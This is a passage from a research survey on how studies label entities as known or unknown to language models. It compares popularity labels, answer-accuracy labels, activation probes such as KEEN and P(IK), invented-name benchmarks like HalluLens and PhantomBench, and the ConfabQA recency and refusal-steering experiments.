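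Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success is enough for "encoded" and a single failure rules out "known". But GPT-5 also recalled more of its encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the text (83 percent) than when it reversed it (74 percent). On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the models. An entity's label can therefore depend on the direction of the question. The same fact may count as evidence that a model knows Oasis and as evidence that it doesn't know the Boardwalk club.

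The study also suggests that popularity labels based on page views may better predict how easily a strong model retrieves a fact than whether it has learned it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most-viewed fifth. But it recalled only 63 percent of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85 percent from the most-viewed. All the facts come from Wikipedia, so this may not apply to entities too obscure to have an article. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

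Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in the activations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured knowledge of a fact as

knowledge = share of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher

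The score could be external, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or it could come from a probe that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. On average, scoring with the probe revealed 40 percent more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama, so researchers can't correct for it with a single constant.

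One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every BMW answer, although Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

The same experiment shows how much the labeling rule matters. The greedy answer was right for 21 percent of the questions, while at least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44 percent. About twice as many facts therefore count as known under the more generous rule, though some of the additional ones are probably guesses. No sample was right for the remaining 56 percent. When the researchers added the true answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer for 9 percent of all questions. So for roughly one in six of the facts that even 1,000 samples would label unknown, the models contained information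 that the probe could use.

That estimate may be somewhat high. The added answer is the only candidate the model didn't write, and the probe could be responding to some other difference between it and the rest. A stricter count, which also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1 percent, still found such cases in 7.2 percent of questions.

Hidden knowledge of this kind matters little when deciding whether a model should answer. A model that gets a question wrong 1,000 times in a row should abstain, whatever its activations contain. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21 to 24 percent, because the right answer was often not among them. Hidden knowledge matters more when researchers use accuracy labels to train or grade a probe. The activations will contain usable information about some facts labeled unknown,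 and a probe that detects it will be marked wrong.

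## Readings of the model's activations before it answers

The model processes a name or a question once, and a trained probe turns the resulting activation into a label before the model writes anything. This works without an answer key, which accuracy labels require, and without the dozens of sampled answers per question that they often require as well. Training the probe does require entities that already have labels, which researchers get from the model's answers, from page views or by inventing names.

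### From an activation to a label

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model once on a prompt that contains the entity's name, without generating an answer.
2. Record the activation at the last token of the name or of the question, at one or more layers.
3. Using entities with existing labels, fit a classifier that predicts the label, or a regression that predicts a number such as accuracy.
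4. Score new entities and call those above a threshold known.

The token where the activation is read determines what the label applies to. A model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the name can't reflect later words. Unless the prompt mentions a particular fact before the name, the probe gives one label for the whole entity. The activation at the end of a question also reflects which fact the question is about, so the label applies to that question.

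Many studies stop before the fourth step and report an AUROC or a correlation, neither of which needs a threshold. An abstention experiment needs one, and a threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". An extra output layer learned to predict these labels from the last token of the question. They trained the rest of the model along with this layer, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe, but later probes follow the same plan.

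On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.86. The same model, trained only on trivia, reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but its Brier score there (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) was a poor 0.19, compared with 0.04 when the training included arithmetic. The trivia-trained models' predicted probabilities were mostly too low on new tasks, so a threshold chosen on trivia would label too many of those questions unknown. When the task was to guess the missing last word of a passage, the predicted probabilities were uniformly low and the AUROC was only 0.61.

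P(IK) also depends on the rest of the prompt. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it was 18 percent on a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. P(IK) therefore predicts whether the model can answer in a given context, and may not reflect what the model has learned about the entity.

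### KEEN: one score per entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, moved from questions to entities. Their probe, KEEN, reads the prompt "This document describes" followed by a name. It takes the activations at the last token of the name from three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way through the model, rescales each number to between 0 and 1, and averages the three layers into one list z. The score is

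KEEN score = sigmoid(w · z)

where w is a list of learned weights and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target is the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly. Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with 5.3 questions each on average, and tested the probe on entities that they had kept out of its training data.

Across six models, the correlation between the score and the model's accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. An experimenter could turn the score and the accuracy into binary labels by splitting each at its median. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation of 0.64 that KEEN reached on LLaMA2 7B means that the probe puts 72 percent of entities on the correct side. Under the same assumptions, page views, with a correlation of 0.27, put 59 percent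 on the correct side, and chance would put 50 percent there. Noise in the measured accuracy limits how well any probe can do. With about five questions per entity, the measured accuracy for an entity that the model gets half right is typically off by 0.2.

The comparison somewhat understates how well page views predict, because a few entities have enormous counts, which weakens a linear correlation. When Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of the counts, KEEN still did better in every case, but one was close. When KEEN was trained to predict the share of true claims in biographies written by Vicuna 13B, its correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for log page views.

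KEEN scores were lower when a model hedged on a larger share of questions, for instance by saying "I don't know". This is encouraging for abstention research, but it is partly a result of training KEEN to predict accuracy. A hedge normally contains no correct answer, so it lowers the model's accuracy.

The fine-tuning experiment is more informative. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities, one at a time, and left the probe unchanged. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, as often happens when a model learns something new, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of the other entities, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

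To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers copied the entity's activations from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers. This brought accuracy back to within 0.01 of its original level on average, so the information was still there, but the later layers had stopped turning it into answers. This is a drawback for an abstention experiment because KEEN would label these entities about as known as before, although the model now got three quarters of the questions about them wrong.

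KEEN's scores are also too high for the least-known entities and too low for the best-known, relative to the model's actual accuracy, so a score cutoff of 0.5 doesn't correspond to an accuracy of 0.5. Like any entity label, the score doesn't identify which facts about the entity the model lacks.

### Question-only probes and outside embeddings

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, returned to individual questions with an even simpler probe. Its direction is the difference between the model's mean activation on questions it answered correctly and its mean activation on those it got wrong. A new question's score is how far its activation lies along that direction. The probe performed robustly with as few as 160 questions.

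The researchers compared this with a predictor that doesn't use the model's activations. It receives an embedding of the question (a list of numbers summarizing its meaning) from a separate OpenAI model, and learns from past results which questions the tested model gets right. They trained both methods on trivia questions and tested them on other kinds of questions. The table gives AUROCs for three of the six models.

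| Model | Input | Trivia | Birth years | Countries of cities | Math word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Outside embedding | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Activations | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | Outside embedding | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | Activations | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Outside embedding | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
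| Llama 3.3 70B | Activations | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

On trivia, the outside embedding outperformed the activations for five of the six models, so a good AUROC there doesn't require access to the model. The activations did better on birth years and cities, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a real signal of the model's competence. That is plausible, but information about how common a name is would also carry over from trivia to birth years. Neither method worked on math word problems.

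Some models replied "I don't know" despite instructions to answer in a set format. The questions that drew this reply had the lowest scores, below those of questions with ordinary wrong answers. Questions about famous people sometimes had high scores even though the model answered them incorrectly. For example, Mistral 7B said that A. A. Milne, who wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born in 1892 instead of 1882, although the question scored near the top of the scale.

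PEEK, introduced by Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, predicts whether a model knows a fact without taking its activations as input. It embeds the whole fact, including the answer, with an outside model and fits one linear layer to make the prediction. Sharma and colleagues tried four definitions of knowing: a correct yes-or-no judgment of the fact, the model's confidence in that judgment, the output of a probe on the model's activations, and whether a fact the model wrote in a biography was true.

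For yes-or-no judgments by Llama 3.1 8B on facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, the best predictor using another model's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.81, while a predictor using Llama's own activations reached 0.61. PEEK also works for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders can't read. But an embedding contains no information about the tested model, so PEEK can only learn which kinds of facts that model tends to get right. Its output is closer to a refined popularity label than to a reading of the model's activations. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge a possible confounder, which is that the embedding models may have learned from text written by GPT models.

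### A probe inherits its label

A supervised probe learns whatever best predicts the labels in its training data, so probes trained on different labels can disagree about an entity even when they use the same activation. For example, a French village may have a name that makes its country obvious, even though few people look it up. A probe trained on page views should label the village unknown. One trained on accuracy on questions about countries should label it known, and one trained on real and invented names may also label it known. Calling all three "knowledge probes" hides these differences in what they predict.

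Random labeling mistakes mostly average out in training, so a probe can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, but they lower its measured score. If a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, a probe that separates the true classes perfectly gets an AUROC of only 0.90. Systematic mistakes are worse because the probe learns them. If lucky guesses about countries count as knowledge, the probe learns to recognize questions about countries, which inflates its AUROC.

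If a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training text ends, a probe for correct answers can do well by detecting mentions of 2025 (Kazei 2026, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*). In Kazei's set of 784 questions, the text alone predicted with up to 95 percent accuracy whether a question was about such a recent event. The set therefore also includes obscure older facts, which the model often gets wrong but whose dates give no hint of this.

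The results depended heavily on what the probe was trained to predict. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correct answers was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor without access to activations, a gain within the noise. A probe that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers gained 7.4 points. When Kazei translated the refusal probe's direction into words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", because the model's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". This probe detects that the model is about to refuse, so using it to label entities as unknown and then testing whether the model abstains on them would be circular.

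Directions can differ even when they are trained on the same target. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate correctness direction on each of their question sets, and those from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles to one another, except for cities and notable people. A direction learned from questions about Olympic medals, for example, evidently captures much that is specific to those questions.

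The type of probe that works can also depend on what it is trained to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear and nonlinear probes were about equally good at predicting how difficult humans find a question. But when predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B would succeed with extensive reasoning, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and the nonlinear one 0.76. Poor performance by a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack the information.

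### Testing whether a probe adds information

The most common test compares the probe with a predictor that sees only the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. On ParaRel it reached 0.83, while a probe on Llama's activations reached 0.89, so Seo and colleagues attribute only the 0.06 difference to the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

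When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. The difference grew to 0.13, which Seo and colleagues take as a sign that the probe now relied more on information about the model. But the encoder scored higher in the first test, which left the probe less room to improve on it. The probe closed 35 percent of the gap between the encoder and a perfect score in the first test and 30 percent in the second, so its contribution may not have grown.

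Researchers can also remove a known shortcut from the activations before training a probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length when predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. An abstention experiment could remove log page views the same way to see what a probe adds to a popularity label.

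A stricter test uses only entities with the same label. If a probe provides information beyond popularity, it should predict which of two equally obscure athletes the model can describe. Kazei came close to this by testing the correctness probe on only the 153 obscure questions, where the Qwen probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the best predictor without activations.

Other models give better results, but a probe that works on one model may add little on another. On PopQA, Kazei's correctness probe beat the baselines by 25 points on Llama 3.2 3B but by only 4 on Qwen3-1.7B. It gained 6 on the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. Most of Llama's gain remained when Kazei left refusals out of the evaluation. When moved between question sets without retraining, the probe kept about 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Llama 3's training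 included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong, which may have strengthened the signal.

Comparing two models is another way to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two models of the same size that had learned from different text, then looked at questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on questions that only A got right and 0.41 on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions that only B got right and 0.41 on those that only A got right. The scores therefore contain a little information specific to each model. Questions that divide two similar models are probably borderline for both, so a large difference was unlikely.

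### Recall is easier to detect than truth

Even a probe that passes these tests may not separate true answers from false ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is recalling a real association between Obama and the city, so a probe may not distinguish this answer from a true one.

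To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 unfinished sentences based on Wikidata facts. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must also fall below that average.

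The mix depends heavily on how popular the subject is:

| Wikipedia page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three groups | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest of three groups | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors thus go from about one in a hundred errors in the lowest group to nearly three in ten in the highest. Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. One of the probes follows KEEN in reading the last token of the subject's name. The AUROCs were:

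| Signal | Llama: unassociated | Llama: associated | Mistral: unassociated | Mistral: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Activation at the end of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Page views alone | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probes detect unassociated errors well, but so do page views, which beat the name probe on Mistral. Associated errors are much harder to detect. The activations contain some information about them, since 0.69 is clearly above chance, but too little for a reliable label. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the definition selects errors that depend strongly on the subject's name. However, disturbing the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, and these tests were not part of the definition.

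Labeling based on recall therefore counts many false answers as known. If a probe removed every unassociated error from the Llama data, 29 percent of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

Training a model to abstain has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new examples, it refused 82 percent of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors to only 33 percent.

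## Invented entities and entities newer than the training data

An experimenter who makes up an athlete can be certain that no model knows any facts about him, and can therefore label him "unknown" without using page views, sampled answers or a probe. Scoring is also easier because any specific claim about the athlete is false, so a grader needs no answer key and only has to decide whether the model abstained.

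The model receives only a name, and an invented name may differ from real names in ways unrelated to missing facts.

### Making up names and checking them

The quickest way to invent an entity is to alter a real name. Ferrando and colleagues found that their feature for unknown entities activates on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". However, a model that answers a question about Michael Joordan with Michael Jordan's birthplace may have corrected a typo, so the "unknown" label is doubtful.

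Mixing parts of several names avoids this. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) swapped words between the names of real species, and between the names of real medicines, to make names like "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal. They made 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) does this on a larger scale. To make technical terms, it joins pieces of words such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" and puts the result into an existing term, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make entities, it takes a phrase common in a category, like "Battle for" among historical events, and attaches a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner". The full set has 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities.

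Researchers can also ask a language model to invent entities. Bang and colleagues had models invent businesses (such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse), events and products. Models often identify their own inventions as nonexistent, so a model tested on names it had invented would have an advantage. The researchers therefore rotated three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them. They collected 1,950 names.

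The next step is to check that nothing real has the invented name. Bang and colleagues looked up species in a database of 145,000 records, but biologists have described about two million species, so a name missing from the database could still belong to a real one. For businesses and events, they searched the web. Jung and Gonen discarded every name that appeared in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. One of the models they tested, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so the exact names they kept were absent from its training text. The check is weaker evidence for other models, and because the corpus ends in 2023, it can't rule out real entities named later.

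Ordinary personal names are the hardest to check. Ferrando and colleagues describe "Wilson Brown" as a nonexistent basketball player, but real people surely have that name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) deals with shared names by adding the person's role, employer and field to the question. Adding these details to an invented name would make it less likely to match a real person, but the model could also use them to make up a plausible answer.

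### HalluLens: two sets of nonexistent entities

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models on the swapped names and the model-invented ones. They counted a name as accepted if the model replied as though the entity were real. The last column below comes from a separate HalluLens test of 5,000 questions based on Wikipedia pages.

| Model | Swapped names accepted | Model-invented names accepted | Wikipedia questions refused |
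|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

All 13 models accepted swapped names more often. A likely reason is that species names follow a strict pattern, so an invented name looks much like the names of thousands of real species that a model has rarely encountered. The name also suggests part of an answer. For example, one Claude model replied that the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" belongs to the genus Koponeniella, which is the first word of its name.

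Llama 3.1 8B accepted few of the invented names, but it also refused most of the Wikipedia questions. In a test with equal numbers of both, only 51 percent of its abstentions would be on invented entities, compared with 50 percent if it abstained at random. For GPT-4o, it would be 93 percent, even though it accepted far more invented names. Some of Llama's refusals on Wikipedia questions were probably justified, because the model doesn't know every fact on Wikipedia. It was wrong on 48 percent of the Wikipedia questions it did answer.

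The Gemma models refused to answer questions about medicines whether or not the medicines existed, so their abstentions on invented medicines are not evidence that they distinguished invented names from real ones.

### PhantomBench: questions that presume existence

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full set of 62,411 names. The table gives these six models' hallucination rates, averaged over 17 categories. The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model did not abstain.

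| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% | 13% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 24% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 86.7% | 77% | 84% |

Gemma 3 12B, for example, placed the invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York.

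A question about where something happened presumes that it happened, and models often answer without challenging that assumption. The gap between question types is largest for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, at its low reasoning setting. On a sample of about 1,000 invented terms, it treated 4 percent as real when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 55 percent and gave a place for 73 percent. An abstention rate therefore depends heavily on the wording of the question, even with the same entities and labels.

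Llama 3.1 8B almost never gave a date for an invented name but accepted 10 percent of invented names as real when asked directly, so presumption isn't the only influence. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning are riskier because they allow a wider range of plausible answers than questions about dates, which need a specific one.

Counting abstentions also misses some fabricated claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false claims about related subjects in 11 of them. For example, a model might correctly say that it knows of no Delta Air train crash and then describe a different incident that never happened.

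Researchers often use invented names as stand-ins for rare real ones, for which answer keys are hard to get. To test this substitution, Jung and Gonen compared abstention on invented names with abstention on rare and common real names from the same sources. The rare names appeared at most 15 times in Dolma and the common ones at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare names and at 0.32 with abstention on common ones.

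This is good evidence that models that are cautious about invented names tend to be cautious about rare real ones. The two correlations may differ partly because many models seldom abstain on common names, which leaves little variation to correlate. A high correlation doesn't mean that the rates are equal. The correlation would be perfect even if every model's abstention rate were 30 percentage points higher on invented names than on rare ones. In Brzezinka's steering study, the unsteered model refused less often on invented athletes than on obscure real ones. Invented names are therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often a model abstains on rare entities.

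### When the name looks wrong

A probe trained on famous and invented names may separate them perfectly because it has learned to detect that the model lacks facts, or only because it has learned to detect that a name looks wrong. Several differences between the two groups could produce the second result.

Name length is the easiest difference to measure. Brzezinka reports that in the first Bielik study, invented athletes had slightly longer names than famous ones, and the number of tokens alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.68. For a later dataset, Brzezinka selected invented names so that this AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.57.

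The parts of a name can also contradict each other. PhantomBench includes a "Polish Amarante municipal election", but Amarante is a town in Portugal, so a model can reject the name without checking whether it has any facts about the election. Other invented names plausibly describe something real. Levamisole is a drug that can damage the skin, so "levamisole dermatitis" is a reasonable name for that damage. A model that explains the term this way without a caveat counts as hallucinating, even though its explanation is sensible. Two people who rated samples of the names found the invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones but clearly less specific (2.6 compared with 3.6 on a five-point scale).

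A model can answer a question about an entity correctly under one name and incorrectly under another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the same questions about real entities under different names. Some answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, particularly with abbreviations such as "NYT" for *The New York Times*. Models sometimes answered incorrectly when given the title of the entity's Wikipedia article but correctly when given another name. An unusual name can therefore make an entity look unknown even though the model has the facts.

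Screening the names with the model can make the problem worse. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) tests models' beliefs about which entities are real and excludes entities that the model misjudged on average beforehand. Four of the five excluded entities were invented. Excluding them is reasonable for studying beliefs, but in an abstention experiment it would remove the invented names most likely to draw false answers.

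Two experiments suggest that the activations reflect more than spelling. Ferrando and colleagues checked whether their features just respond to improbable tokens, which odd names contain. On ordinary web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with token probability. However, the features fired on fewer than one token in a hundred, so they could hardly have correlated strongly with a probability that varies at every token. The tokens that activated the unknown-entity feature tended to be somewhat less predictable than average.

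The other experiment is more persuasive. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) compared questions about famous entities with questions about invented or unknown ones in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins and airports. A classifier trained on Llama 3 8B's activations for the celebrity questions was 92 to 99 percent accurate on the other seven categories. Spelling cues would probably not carry over so well from people to proteins. A second classifier, trained on questions that need no facts, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, was close to chance on the original questions, although odd spelling should have been just as visible in both sets. This doesn't rule out the name's appearance as a cause, because the model's activations may reflect an odd name only when a question calls for facts.

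Even an invented entity that looks completely real can't represent partial knowledge, such as when a model knows a footballer's country but not his club. A probe trained on famous and invented names is therefore not trained on such cases.

### Obscure and recent entities as controls

Obscure real entities help show whether a probe detects unfamiliarity or the look of invented names, because their names are real but the model has learned few facts about them. If a probe trained on famous and invented athletes scores obscure athletes like the invented ones, it is probably detecting unfamiliarity. Scores close to those of the famous athletes suggest that it is probably detecting how the names look. The Bielik results were in between. Probes separated obscure athletes from invented ones, but less reliably than they separated famous athletes from invented ones. This could reflect slight familiarity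 with the obscure athletes or some difference between their names and the invented ones.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tests the effect of how a name sounds. Its 115 questions include 30 about obvious inventions like "Karvistan", 30 about more plausible ones like the "Treaty of Valmora", 20 about obscure real facts, and 10 about real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu. If a steered model refuses to name the capital of Vanuatu but still answers about France, the cause may be the sound of the name or the fact that Vanuatu is discussed much less. The fair comparison is therefore with equally obscure countries whose names sound ordinary.

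Entities that first appeared after a model's training text ends are another useful control, because their names are real but the model should have no facts about them. Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after August 2024. The table gives the share of titles on which each feature fired.

| Model | Unknown-entity feature | Known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
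| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The features responded in the expected direction to real names, so they don't depend on artificial spelling. But in the Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature would miss nearly half the songs if used for labeling. Song titles are difficult because a new song often has the same title as an older one, or a title made of common words. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data.

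### ConfabQA: recent facts and forced refusals

Recent entities introduce a clue of their own, which is the date. A question about a 2025 film usually mentions 2025, and a model can learn to decline such questions without assessing what it knows. Kazei's 784 questions, published as ConfabQA, cover science, history, culture and cinema. The obscure older facts among them, which keep a probe for correct answers from relying on dates alone, were probably in the training text. One question asks who won the Oscar for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). Qwen3-1.7B gave these answers:

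| Category | Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known older facts | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure older facts | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Recent facts | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model got 156 questions about older facts wrong and refused none of them. It refused only recent questions, so the apparent recency of a question seems to trigger refusals, rather than a general ability to detect when it lacks the answer. An experiment that used only recent entities as its unknowns would greatly overstate how well this model abstains.

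The "recent" label is also unreliable. By their recorded dates, 107 of the 488 recent questions concern facts from before the dataset's cutoff, and some of those dates are wrong. In science, the model did better on recent questions (42 percent correct) than on older ones (29 percent), apparently because later training included facts about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX. An automated check of 400 recent questions flagged 22 with wrong answers or false premises and 43 that were ambiguous. Kazei repeated the main probe comparisons with labels from a grader that searched the web, and the probes still outperformed predictors that saw only the text.

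As the previous section described, ConfabQA's probes for correct answers added little on Qwen, while those for upcoming refusals added more. Question dates alone don't explain the refusal probe's advantage, because among recent questions it was still 87 percent accurate, compared with 77 percent for the best predictor without activations. Across all questions, its advantage was 16 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B but only 2 points on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, which left few wrong answers for comparison.

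Kazei then tested whether the refusal direction could turn wrong answers into refusals. For 30 recent questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, Kazei added the direction once, at the last token of the prompt, scaled to about 0.9 times the length of the activation. Afterwards, 97 percent of the replies began with a typical refusal opening such as "As", but only nine of the 30 were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. When asked who directed *Emilia Pérez*, the steered model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director.

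For comparison, Kazei forced the reply to start with a chosen word without changing the activations. Starting with "As" produced 11 refusals out of 30, and "No" produced eight. Thirty questions are too few to show that the methods are equally effective, but there is no sign that changing the activations did more than choose the first word. Applying the same activation change to 30 questions that Qwen had answered correctly left 17 answers correct, made nine wrong and turned four into refusals.

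When Kazei derived the direction from the difference of means between refusals and wrong answers, it pointed partly toward words like "current" and "present", so it had picked up recency along with refusal. A steering direction built from recent entities may also pick up recency, and then have less effect on questions about obscure older entities. The measured abstention rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Looking only at the first word would have put Qwen's rate at 97 percent instead of 30.

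## The same entities under several labels

Most studies use a single kind of label, so comparing labels between studies also means comparing different models, entities and questions. In July 2026, Brzezinka published two studies that apply several kinds of label to the same entities. The first covers the Bielik models, and a larger follow-up adds page views and three more model families.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

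Besides athletes, the Bielik study covers cities, writers and musicians. Each of the four types has 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones, which makes 504 questions per model. Brzezinka presumed, without counting, that the famous names, such as Chopin and Warsaw, are common in training text.

Brzezinka read the activations with a probe and also with a measure that needs no training, which is how concentrated the activity in a layer is:

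share of a unit = its squared activation / sum of all squared activations in the layer

concentration = sum of the squared shares

A layer with a single active unit has a concentration of 1, and a layer with 1,000 equally active units has a concentration of 0.001. The better of concentration and a related measure, entropy, separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model and type of entity. The probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Concentration and entropy still depend partly on labels, because Brzezinka used labels to pick the best layer. They also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97, so the result doesn't depend on invented spellings.

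The table compares the probe's results with the number of famous athletes that count as known under four accuracy rules. Each rule uses the same five answers per athlete.

| Bielik model | Probe, famous vs. invented | Strict grading, all 5 right | Lenient grading, all 5 right | Lenient, at least 4 | Lenient, at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
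| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 | 37 | 41 |

For the smallest model, the popularity label marks all 42 athletes as known, while the accuracy label marks between 0 and 19. Some of the strict failures come from the grading. Answers stopped after 64 tokens, and the strict judge made no allowance for sentences cut off at that limit. Answers also counted as wrong when the software couldn't read the judge's verdict.

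The probe's results hardly change with model size because telling Robert Lewandowski from an invented player is easy enough that all four models reach the top of the scale. The smallest model may still be less familiar with Polish athletes than the largest.

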